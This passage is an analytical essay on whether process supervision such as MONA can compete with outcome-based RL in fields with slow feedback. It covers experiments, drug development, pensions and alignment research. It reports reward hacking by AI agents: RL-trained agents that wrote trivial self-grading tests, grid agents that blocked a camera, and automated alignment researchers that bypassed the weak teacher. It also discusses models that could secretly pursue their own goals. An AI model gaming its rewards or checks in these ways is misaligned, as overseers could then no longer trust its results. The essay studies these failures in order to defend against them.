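*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem. Models had to guess a hidden answer and could first pay to use tools that gave imperfect clues. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible strategy. Models rewarded for the final answer came closest to that strategy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue behaved more as if they were following a short-sighted rule, under which a tool is used only for the value of its next result alone.

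That rule misses clues that are useful only together. Knowing which hinge breaks in winter may not help the bicycle adviser much until it also finds a supplier of stronger hinges. When Wu and colleagues gave each step more credit for later progress, the models gradually switched to the better strategy. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between final-answer and one-step rewards when it read about the tools in ordinary English.

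Wu and colleagues also prove that training on step rewards leads to the best outcomes if, in every situation, each action that is best according to the step rewards is also best for the outcome, even if the rewards aren't numerically accurate. The short-sighted reward in their experiment measured only immediate progress, whereas a MONA overseer tries to forecast how useful a step will be later, so the experiment is evidence about bad overseers rather than about MONA in general.

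According to Byrnes, process supervision still loses good steps that people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. A rival trained on judgments of its finished plans shares the loss to the extent that the plans themselves look strange. If the adviser recommends a price that seems absurd, a manager who reads the plan will mark it down, just as an overseer would. But if only the steps leading to the plan were strange, as with the couriers, the rival loses nothing.

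A rival that trains on first-year earnings has the biggest advantage. Nobody has to understand its emails, its requests for information or its prices, as long as they raise earnings within the year. The performance loss Byrnes describes is therefore smallest in fields where rivals train on judgments of their products and have no good early measure of outcomes.

### Could a judge be good enough?

In 2025 Kokotajlo raised a related worry about MONA, asking whether an agent trained on judgements of its steps would learn to please the judges without getting anything done. Shah replied with the example of an agent that books a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". But the overseer sees everything the agent has done so far, so they would probably approve going back and clicking on "Book". Shah expected the agent to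 be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. That would prevent many silly mistakes, and he thought it seemed safe. Showing the result together with the history partly solves Byrnes's problem of missing context. This works best on short tasks, because an overseer can read the history of a restaurant booking in seconds but might need months to read two years of work on an aeroplane.

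Caleb Biddulph, another of MONA's developers, proposed having AI debaters argue for and against each step in front of a human judge. He thought it fairly safe to assume that agents below superhuman level couldn't fool the debaters and judge so thoroughly that their feedback became useless. With a person involved, the agent at least wouldn't learn to do obviously bad things. He accepted that an intelligent enough agent, or a long enough chain of reasoning, might eventually confuse the judge completely. Rivals whose judges score only finished work would probably run into the same problem sooner.

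Neither reply shows that step judgements are as good as the rival's proxy. Shah himself said that by far the biggest open question about MONA was how to produce approval that makes a system perform well, and that he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it. He expected that developers who turned to MONA only when ordinary RL started causing trouble would get bad results at first, because they would have had no practice producing approval.

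### What MONA's experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues built a task in which an agent writes both a program and the tests used to grade it. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a short programming problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. A fixed copy of Gemini rated the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The main reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

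The experiment compared ten training runs of ordinary RL with ten of MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary RL, the reward for the program also reinforced how the agent had written the tests. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained with ordinary RL were cheating. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, one of them wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

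The agents trained with ordinary RL earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate tests that neither group had seen, so process supervision improved performance on the measure people care about. The approval was far from perfect, since it ignored coverage, and it didn't come from a stronger model. However, the researchers designed the task to make this trick possible, so the result doesn't show how often process supervision would do better on ordinary tasks. It is most relevant where the agent can influence the proxy a rival trains on, as the bicycle adviser can influence first-year earnings by choosing a cheap hinge.

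MONA also left the agent able to cheat in a single step, by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the memorised answer. In this experiment, the length penalty outweighed the reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

Their other performance test used a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects it. But the agent receives a point for each box, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers could calculate exactly how useful each move was for the intended behaviour. They used these values as a perfect forecast, then added random errors to imitate a worse overseer. They also varied the number of later steps whose rewards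 counted, from none in MONA to all in ordinary RL.

With perfect forecasts, the MONA agent behaved as intended, while agents that counted rewards from many later steps learned to block the camera. As the forecasts got noisier, the MONA agent behaved as intended less consistently, but counting rewards over a few more steps could make up for this. Even with large forecast errors, the researchers could find a number of steps at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. With no forecast, the agent had to count rewards over more steps to solve the task.

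Heath later reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary RL in this grid and tried overseers that had learned their forecasts. The agent trained under one of these overseers didn't cheat but seldom finished the job properly. In both studies, a poor overseer could leave MONA with an agent that was safe but not very useful. We should expect this kind of loss in fields where outcomes arrive slowly, because forecasts there are likely to be noisy.

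A bicycle company could try the same remedy by letting a few later steps count toward the reward. It might reward the decision to consult couriers partly by whether the next version of the design improves, without waiting for sales. Farquhar and colleagues found that they could safely count more steps when blocking the camera required more boxes. But a company can't know in advance how many steps the easiest trick in its business takes.

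### How much could a good forecast achieve?

In theory, MONA doesn't have to lose any performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if each step's approval reward equals the true value of the resulting situation, assuming the best possible actions from then on. An overseer who could forecast these values accurately would have approved of move 37.

They also prove a result that assumes less about the overseer. Suppose the overseer can't find the best strategy but can accurately predict how well they would do if they took over after each step. A system trained on those predictions does at least as well as the overseer would alone. For example, an overseer might expect a profit of 6 million euros if they ran the whole launch themselves, starting with their usual survey of customers in shops. They might expect 6.4 million if the adviser first surveyed people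 who had returned bicycles and the overseer then took over. MONA trains the adviser to choose the second survey, and the adviser can then look for a similar improvement at the next step.

The guarantee requires accurate predictions of the overseer's own results, and few managers know what they would earn over six years. It also doesn't ensure that the system will match a rival, which could be far better than the overseer.

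### Six ways to approve a step

Applied to the proposal to consult thirty couriers, Farquhar and colleagues' six ways to construct the approval reward work like this, with the safest first:

| How the overseer decides | When the couriers would win approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts finishing the launch themselves | The overseer would know how to use the couriers' answers | The adviser can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
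| Predicts how useful the step is if the adviser carries on | The overseer sees that the adviser could learn something from couriers | The overseer misses the value of an unfamiliar idea |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters expect the answers to raise profit | The forecasters may foresee that a trick will pay and not say that it is a trick |
| Finishes the launch in a simulator | The overseer does better in the simulator with the answers | The adviser can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
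| Has the adviser finish the launch in a simulator | The adviser does better in the simulator with the answers | Tricks that work in the simulator win approval |
| Waits for the real result and calculates approval from it | The bicycle makes more money | This is ordinary RL, so any trick that pays wins approval |

The researchers think the most cautious option is probably too strict. They expect that predicting how useful a step will be, assuming the agent continues, will often be the right choice. Their main experiments with language models used this kind of approval.

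With a perfect simulator, letting the agent finish the task gives it much the same incentives as ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator protects against some tricks by accident, because the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues think this approach gives up most of MONA's benefits and say a developer might as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

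When the approval an agent receives depends on what happens after it acts, the agent has a reason to influence those later events, no matter who carries out the remaining steps. This is why reward hacking returned in the experiments when approval depended on how a task turned out.

### Better forecasts, weaker protection

A predictor trained on the outcomes of old launches comes closest to the prediction market in the table. Suppose that, in the selection model, consulting this predictor raises the correlation of the overseer's judgements from 0.4 to 0.48, while the rival's stays at 0.5. The cost of process supervision would then fall from 250,000 euros per launch to 50,000.

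But such a predictor learns whatever made money in the past. If companies that exaggerated the range of their electric bicycles earned more, the predictor will forecast high earnings for a plan that does the same. The overseer sees only the forecast, approves the plan and teaches the adviser to exaggerate. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger with prediction markets, where traders might notice a trick and bet that it will succeed without telling the overseer.

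The overseer could reject any step whose high forecast nobody can explain. This would restore much of the protection but also bring back some of the performance loss, because some of the rejected steps would be discoveries like the couriers.

Some protection remains even if the overseer follows the predictor blindly. The predictor's data come from other companies' launches, so the adviser can't earn approval by manipulating its own customers or accounts. The adviser also gets no reward for using early steps to make later ones look better. It can still learn to propose individual steps that the predictor overrates, as any system trained against a fixed predictor can. How much protection a developer should give up for a better forecast is an empirical question that Farquhar and colleagues left to future work. Heath has only begun to test it, in small grid experiments.

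### The pull towards one overall measure

A company that starts with careful step judgements may not keep them, because of the pressure Ought describes to tune a whole system to one overall measure. Suppose the bicycle adviser has one part that forecasts demand and another that uses the forecast to set the price, and the company tunes both to increase first-year earnings. If the pricing part tends to charge too much, tuning can compensate by making the forecasting part report too little demand, which lowers the price. Earnings improve, but the number labelled "demand" is no longer a forecast of demand, and a manager who uses it to plan production will order too few frames.

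Ought thinks this pressure will weaken as people get better at building process-based systems, because tuning will gain them less. It also suggests that advanced systems could help regulate themselves by checking proposed changes and rejecting any that leave a part without a clear role of its own. One reader objected that a system's maintainers would have little reason to include such a rule, because they would be under strong pressure to improve the overall result. Another replied that they might want the rule for their own benefit, since a system tuned to a single measure may fail when conditions change. Ought concedes that its account assumes a fairly sharp distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

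Slow outcomes reduce this pressure in one way, because a company can't tune its adviser to six-year profit, the most tempting measure. But they also make the pressure harder to resist. The company can tune to first-year earnings and see them rise within a year, while any damage to the final outcome would take much longer to appear. A manager who wanted to keep the step judgements would have to argue against a visible improvement without evidence yet that it was harmful.

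### Overseers need results too

The selection model gave overseers a correlation of 0.4 whether profits took one night or six years to arrive. In practice, slow feedback also prevents overseers from finding out which of their judgements were wrong. Suppose that with overnight results they would improve until their correlation reached 0.7. The table shows the cost in millions of euros per launch, with the rival's correlation falling from 1 to 0.5 because of the delay:

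| Overseer's correlation, overnight results | Overseer's correlation, six-year delay | Cost, overnight results | Cost, six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, delay still makes process supervision more competitive, but it saves 0.5 million euros instead of 1.25 million. In the last row, delay degrades the overseer's judgement as much as the rival's training signal, so it saves nothing. Premise 4 is therefore hardest to defend in fields where nobody has ever had good feedback, although the rival's judges and rubrics will often be poor there for the same reason.

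Overseers can get some practice from old cases. A company could show them launch plans from ten years ago, ask them to forecast the profits, and then reveal the actual figures. This would expose general faults in their judgement, such as too much faith in new features. The practice would help less with judging steps that no company has tried. In fields with few finished cases, overseers might not get enough practice to improve much. Experience in a field may not be enough either, since the quick judgements of the AI researchers in Wen and colleagues' study were no better than chance.

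## Which fields have outcomes too slow to train on?

An overseer who never sees results has little chance to improve, and a rival who never sees them has little to train on. Whether a field puts both in that position depends on more than the length of the wait. Lenders can train on slow loans because they have so many of them, while the bicycle company has too few launches at any speed. Six questions separate such cases:

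1. How long is the delay between a decision and its final outcome?
2. How many comparable cases finish each year?
3. Is there a usable archive of past decisions, the circumstances behind them and their results?
4. Is there a surrogate that researchers have checked against the final outcome?
5. Is there a simulator that stays accurate for plans nobody has tried?
6. Does the field change so much before results return that they are out of date?

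The delay, the number of cases and the pace of change determine whether a rival can train directly on final outcomes. If it can't, it may be able to use an archive, a surrogate or a simulator instead. A field fully meets the argument's conditions only if direct training and all three alternatives work poorly, because a rival needs only one that works well. Skill learned on fast tasks doesn't count as another route, because both sides can often start from the same model.

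The table applies the questions to eleven fields. Most entries are rough judgements, and several fields would move up or down if the task were defined differently.

| Field | Delay | Cases finishing each year | Archive | Surrogate | Simulator | Out of date by then? | Too slow to train on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to hours | Billions | Large | Good | Run the code | No | No |
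| Online advertising | Minutes to weeks | Billions | Large | Fair | Hardly needed | Rarely | No |
| Chip layout | Months | Few | Moderate | Good | Good | Slowly | No |
| Subscription businesses | 1 to 3 years | Tens of thousands per company | Good | Good for familiar offers | Poor | Partly | No, though slow |
| Drug development | 10 years or more | About 50 US approvals | Large, partly private | Strong to absent | Poor | Partly | Partly |
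| Treatment of chronic disease | 5 to 20 years | Millions of patients | Large, with hidden causes | Strong to absent | Partial | Slowly | Partly |
| Education | 20 years or more | Millions of pupils | Good in some countries | Partial | Poor | Often | Partly |
| National policy | 5 to 50 years | A few reforms | Small | Mostly weak | Partial | Often | Mostly |
| Company strategy and venture investment | 5 to 15 years | Many, but few comparable | Missing many failures | Weak | Poor | Usually | Mostly |
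| Infrastructure meant to last | 30 to 100 years | Few | Small | Partial | Good for structures, poor for demand | Usually | Mostly |
| Forecasts over decades | 20 to 50 years | Few | Small | Weak | Rarely good | Often | Mostly |

### Where rivals don't have to wait

Software and online advertising produce outcomes quickly enough to train on. Chip layout also allows fast feedback, even though a factory needs months to make a chip, because engineers have physics-based software that predicts how a layout will perform. In 2021, Google researchers described an RL system that learned to place the blocks of a chip, with a reward calculated from estimates of wire length and congestion. Google could train it without waiting for chips to be manufactured, though other researchers dispute whether it beats conventional layout software.

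Subscription revenue takes longer to arrive, but a business with many subscribers can learn a lot from a few months of data, as The Boston Globe's discounts showed. Delay probably does little, then, to make process supervision more competitive there.

Even in advertising, some outcomes are slow to arrive. A music service learns within minutes whether somebody clicked on an advert, but Pandora needed almost two years to find out how the number of adverts affects whether people keep listening.

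### Drug development, question by question

The drug industry's median clinical development time reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). For the decade to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for phase I trials, which mainly test safety, and 3.6 years for phase II, which looks for signs of benefit. Phase III, which tests the drug in many more patients, took 3.3 years, and regulatory review took another 1.3. Outcomes continue to emerge after approval. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs, and only 49% met a modest standard of market success in that time. Sales are a crude measure of benefit, especially for rare diseases, but a developer who wanted to train on them would wait about twenty years from the first trial.

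The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 and has averaged about 47 a year since 2016, according to its report *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* notes that only about 10% of the candidates that enter trials win approval. At that rate, roughly 470 candidates probably succeed or fail each year.

Suppose a company has a new method of choosing candidates that would raise the success rate from 10% to 15%. By the rule for comparing two options, it needs about 350 candidates chosen by each method, or 700 in all, to detect the improvement. The whole industry finishes that many in about a year and a half, but a company that finishes ten a year would need 70 years.

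A system that designs trials has many more cases to train on than one that chooses drugs. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main goal in 2025, and another 1,002 that ended early. That is roughly ten times the number of drug candidates.

Drug development has a large archive of past outcomes. *Need for NAMs* compiles 25 publications on what happened to drug candidates that entered trials from 1963 onwards, and the largest analysis covers 21,143 compounds. A rival could use such records to train a model to predict which candidates will succeed. But companies keep much of what they knew when they chose a candidate private, and nobody knows how the compounds they rejected would have done. Many of the older records also concern different kinds of drug from those now in development.

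Some diseases have much better surrogates than others. For high blood pressure, a rival could train on readings taken after two months. A trial report quoted in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* justifies this measure with a meta-analysis of 123 trials and 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure were associated with proportionally fewer strokes, cases of heart failure and deaths. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that researchers have also validated the rate of kidney function decline as a surrogate.

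Blood glucose is a less dependable guide in diabetes. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, which lowered glucose effectively but later left the European market over concerns about heart disease. The problem is worse in chronic Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. Its harm can take years or decades to appear, and doctors have no readily available test that reliably shows a cure, according to *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points*.

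Regulators accept many surrogates that nobody has checked thoroughly. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) describes a review of 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients. Researchers have checked cancer surrogates more, but only one of 15 FDA validation studies found a strong correlation between a surrogate and survival, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*. Accelerated approval lets patients have a drug on early evidence, usually from a surrogate, while trials continue. Cancer drugs received about three-quarters of the 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance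 on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals*.

Simulators of patients include animals, lab-grown tissue and computer models. They can rule out some bad candidates, but nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail, even though companies normally test them in animals or tissue first. It can also take a long time to discover that an animal study was misleading. For multiple sclerosis drugs, *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development* found a median of 9 years from the first animal study to approval, and 11 years from the first animal study to failure in trials.

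Finally, competing treatments improve during those years, although human biology stays the same. More than 20 new drugs for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, have reached American patients since 2003. A drug that would have been a clear advance when its trials began may be unremarkable by the time they end. Findings about biology stay useful for longer, so old results lose less value in drug development than in the market for bicycles.

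### A one-year test for a ten-year disease

Myeloma also shows how a better surrogate can make a slow task trainable. Survival is a very slow outcome because newly diagnosed patients typically live for 7 to 10 years. The FDA used to rely on the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. But the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), explains that new treatments have pushed this rate above 90% in newly diagnosed patients. That makes it hard to use the rate to show that one treatment is better than another. By the same rule as before, distinguishing a response rate of 60% from one of 40% takes about 50 patients per treatment, while distinguishing 93% from 90% takes nearly 700.

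In January 2026 the FDA therefore proposed accepting a more sensitive measure, *minimal residual disease*, which means the few cancer cells that remain after treatment. Laboratory tests can find one such cell among 100,000 normal cells. A company could compare the share of patients with no detectable cancer after 9 or 12 months. The proposal draws on pooled data from many earlier trials, and in 2024 the agency's outside advisers unanimously supported this use of the measure.

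This could give a rival nearly ten rounds of learning in a decade instead of one. But the surrogate has limits where RL would be most useful. The pooled trials didn't include CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells, and the FDA says it is unknown whether the results apply to them. The FDA also considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment, which aims to keep the disease away after an initial response. If a system invented a completely new kind of therapy, it would also be unknown whether the results apply to that therapy.

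The FDA prefers randomised trials that go on to measure survival after the early test. These would show if a surrogate had stopped predicting survival, but only years later. Some respondents want the agency to extend the approach to other blood cancers, according to RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*.

### Most jobs contain both kinds of task

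Many of a drug company's tasks give feedback much sooner than survival data would. A chemist who wants a molecule to bind to a particular protein can make it and measure the result within days or weeks. An automated laboratory can do this for many molecules at once, so a developer could train a system on real binding measurements. But whether that protein was the right one to target depends on whether patients get better, and more laboratory robots wouldn't make that result arrive sooner if the disease progresses slowly.

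Early results from drugs developed with AI fit this pattern. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of such drugs at small companies succeeded in phase I over the most recent three years, a much higher rate than other drugs at similar companies. In phase II, where benefit to patients matters more, they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished phase III to judge. Most of these projects used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known target. Perhaps AI has improved most at the part of drug development with quick feedback, but the number of drugs is small.

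Treating chronic disease involves a similar mix of tasks. A system that chooses between existing blood-pressure drugs gets a training case from every patient and a good surrogate outcome within months. A system that tries to prevent dementia has to wait decades for outcomes, and hospital records leave out some of the causes, as they do for sepsis.

In education, a teacher can find out within a week whether a class understands fractions, but it takes much longer to learn whether good teaching leads to a better life, and earlier measures can mislead. In 2011, Raj Chetty and colleagues followed up children from a 1980s experiment in Tennessee that had randomly assigned them to kindergarten classes. Children in better classes had higher test scores at first. Most of that advantage had faded by their early teens, but it reappeared in their earnings as adults. A system trained on test scores at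 age 13 would therefore have placed little value on the quality of a kindergarten class.

### Enrolling workers in a pension

National policy comes closer to meeting all the conditions. Suppose a government wants an AI adviser to decide whether employers should enrol workers in a pension automatically, how much they should pay in, and when they may withdraw money. The final outcome is whether people have enough to live on in old age.

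Someone who starts work at 22 may retire at 67, so the outcome of a pension rule can take 45 years to arrive. Millions of workers are in the system at once, enough to compare two versions of a rule within one country if the government assigns workers to them at random. But a national rule also affects wages, employers and financial markets, and for those effects the whole country is a single case. Few countries have introduced automatic enrolment nationally; New Zealand did so in 2007 and Britain began in 2012.

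Records of automatic pension enrolment don't go back far enough to show its effects over a lifetime. One of the best-known early studies concerns an American company that started enrolling new employees automatically in 1998. A person who joined at 22 that year is now 50. Older records don't help, because they cover pensions that people had to sign up for themselves.

An obvious surrogate is the share of workers who join a workplace savings plan, and automatic enrolment raises it sharply. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues studied nine American plans and found that many employees changed jobs, lost employer contributions or withdrew their savings when they left. After accounting for this, they found that automatic enrolment increased long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. An adviser trained on participation would have greatly overrated the policy. Saving itself is a better surrogate,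 but it doesn't show whether people will borrow more elsewhere or what their investments will earn.

Governments do have simulators. The trustees of Social Security, the American state pension, project its finances 75 years ahead. They know much about the number of future pensioners, most of whom are already alive, but must make assumptions about wages, births and employment. After a major reform in 1983, they expected the reserves to last until the 2060s, but by the early 2020s they expected them to run out in the mid-2030s. A simulator like this helps compare the direct costs of two rules, but a rival that optimised a policy against it would be relying on projections that may be wrong by decades.

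The world will also change over 45 years. People may live longer, change jobs more often or lose work to AI, so a rule that suited workers in 2026 may not suit their grandchildren. All four routes therefore work poorly for the overall design of a pension system.

Many smaller decisions in the same ministry are easy to train on. Officials can send two versions of a letter to random groups of workers and count the replies within weeks. Some larger policy questions can be trained on too, since early results predicted the long-term effect of the Californian job-training programme well, though they did so poorly for Job Corps.

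### Companies, bridges and distant forecasts

Venture investors face long delays and very noisy results. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 13.5 years between a company's first financing and its drug's approval. The figure covers nine companies, which shows how scarce comparable cases are, and it excludes all the start-ups that failed.

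Suppose one investment in a hundred becomes a great success, and a better method of choosing would raise this to 1.5 in a hundred. By the usual rule, an investor would need about 4,000 investments made with each method to tell the two methods apart. A fund that makes 20 a year would need 400 years, even if every company succeeded or failed immediately. The price in a start-up's next funding round is known much sooner, but it depends on what is fashionable as well as what will eventually make money. A company choosing its own strategy usually has even fewer cases, as the bicycle maker does.

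Some outcomes of infrastructure projects are easier to simulate than others. Engineers can use physics to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and can quickly wear out samples of steel and concrete in a laboratory, but they have no equally reliable way to predict how many people will want to cross the bridge in 60 years. A developer could therefore train a system to design the bridge, but would struggle to train one to decide whether a city should build it.

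Forecasts over decades show the same division. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what later happened. That rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the emissions and other influences on climate that the original scientists had assumed and those that actually occurred. Physics made part of the problem predictable, but the scientists also had to guess what people would do. Most forecasts about politics or technology can't rely on physics in this way.

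### Alignment research

Ought counts AI alignment research as a long-horizon task, but some of it gets feedback in less than an hour. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by the tools that people have for checking it:

| Kind of research | Example from alignment | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Making a model flatter its users less often | A score on a benchmark |
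| Normal science | Finding out how a model represents a falsehood internally | Experiments and predictions |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether a plan for controlling superhuman AI would work | Thinking and arguing |

This classification doesn't depend on how difficult the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research because scientists could test its predictions.

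Anthropic has already automated some research of the first kind. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under the guidance of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if the strong model reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and about $18,000 of computing.

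Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and warns that most alignment problems lack one. Even this measure was an imperfect guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the AI researchers had worked on, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. Some of the AI researchers also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

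*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, so a team of five automated researchers could test many methods within two days. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark they hadn't seen. When they could use only one benchmark to guide their work, the improvement didn't carry over in this way.

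Neither project used these scores to train the AI researchers, but a developer could. A rival in this part of alignment research would have thousands of quick results, although each is a proxy for how a model will behave in use. More serious failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days at a time, according to the August study. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than general ability, which is easier to measure.

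Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science too, because he expects commercial pressure to improve how people evaluate it. One reader of his essay objected that people can check a mistake that an AI system points out, but can't as easily check its assurance that a paper has none. Carlsmith replied that other sciences would have the same problem, so it gives no special reason to expect alignment to be harder.

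The lack of outcomes is most severe in conceptual research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when AI systems help decide whether their successor is safe. Their research is meant to estimate the probability that the successor is secretly pursuing its own goals. To observe the answer directly, developers would have to give the successor an opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it took it. The result might arrive within a day, but nobody could safely collect one such result, let alone thousands.

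The alternatives to direct observation are also weak. There is no archive of past decisions to release superhuman systems. Honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal activity could serve as surrogates, but nobody has been able to check them against how such a system behaves when it could do real damage. Researchers can experiment on weaker models, but a stronger one may behave differently, and each generation brings new abilities. The high-level judgements in alignment therefore meet the conditions about as fully as any task, although the danger of observing their outcomes is a bigger obstacle than the delay.

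Bowkis and colleagues also point out that evidence is hard to combine when papers may share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same mistaken or untested assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, which leaves the probability of danger at about 33%. A person can read every paper carefully, find no errors and still wrongly treat them as independent.

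A shortage of outcomes holds back outcome-based training in this kind of research, but it doesn't improve the overseer's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors when they judge these tasks. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval would teach it to avoid the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. Dividing the work into smaller judgements, as Ought recommends, helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Some of the parts will still be difficult, and existing methods don't combine judgements well when they share the same assumptions.

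One of their proposals is to practise on research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could test whether non-experts with AI assistance reach the right conclusions, and which ways of reviewing the work help them most.
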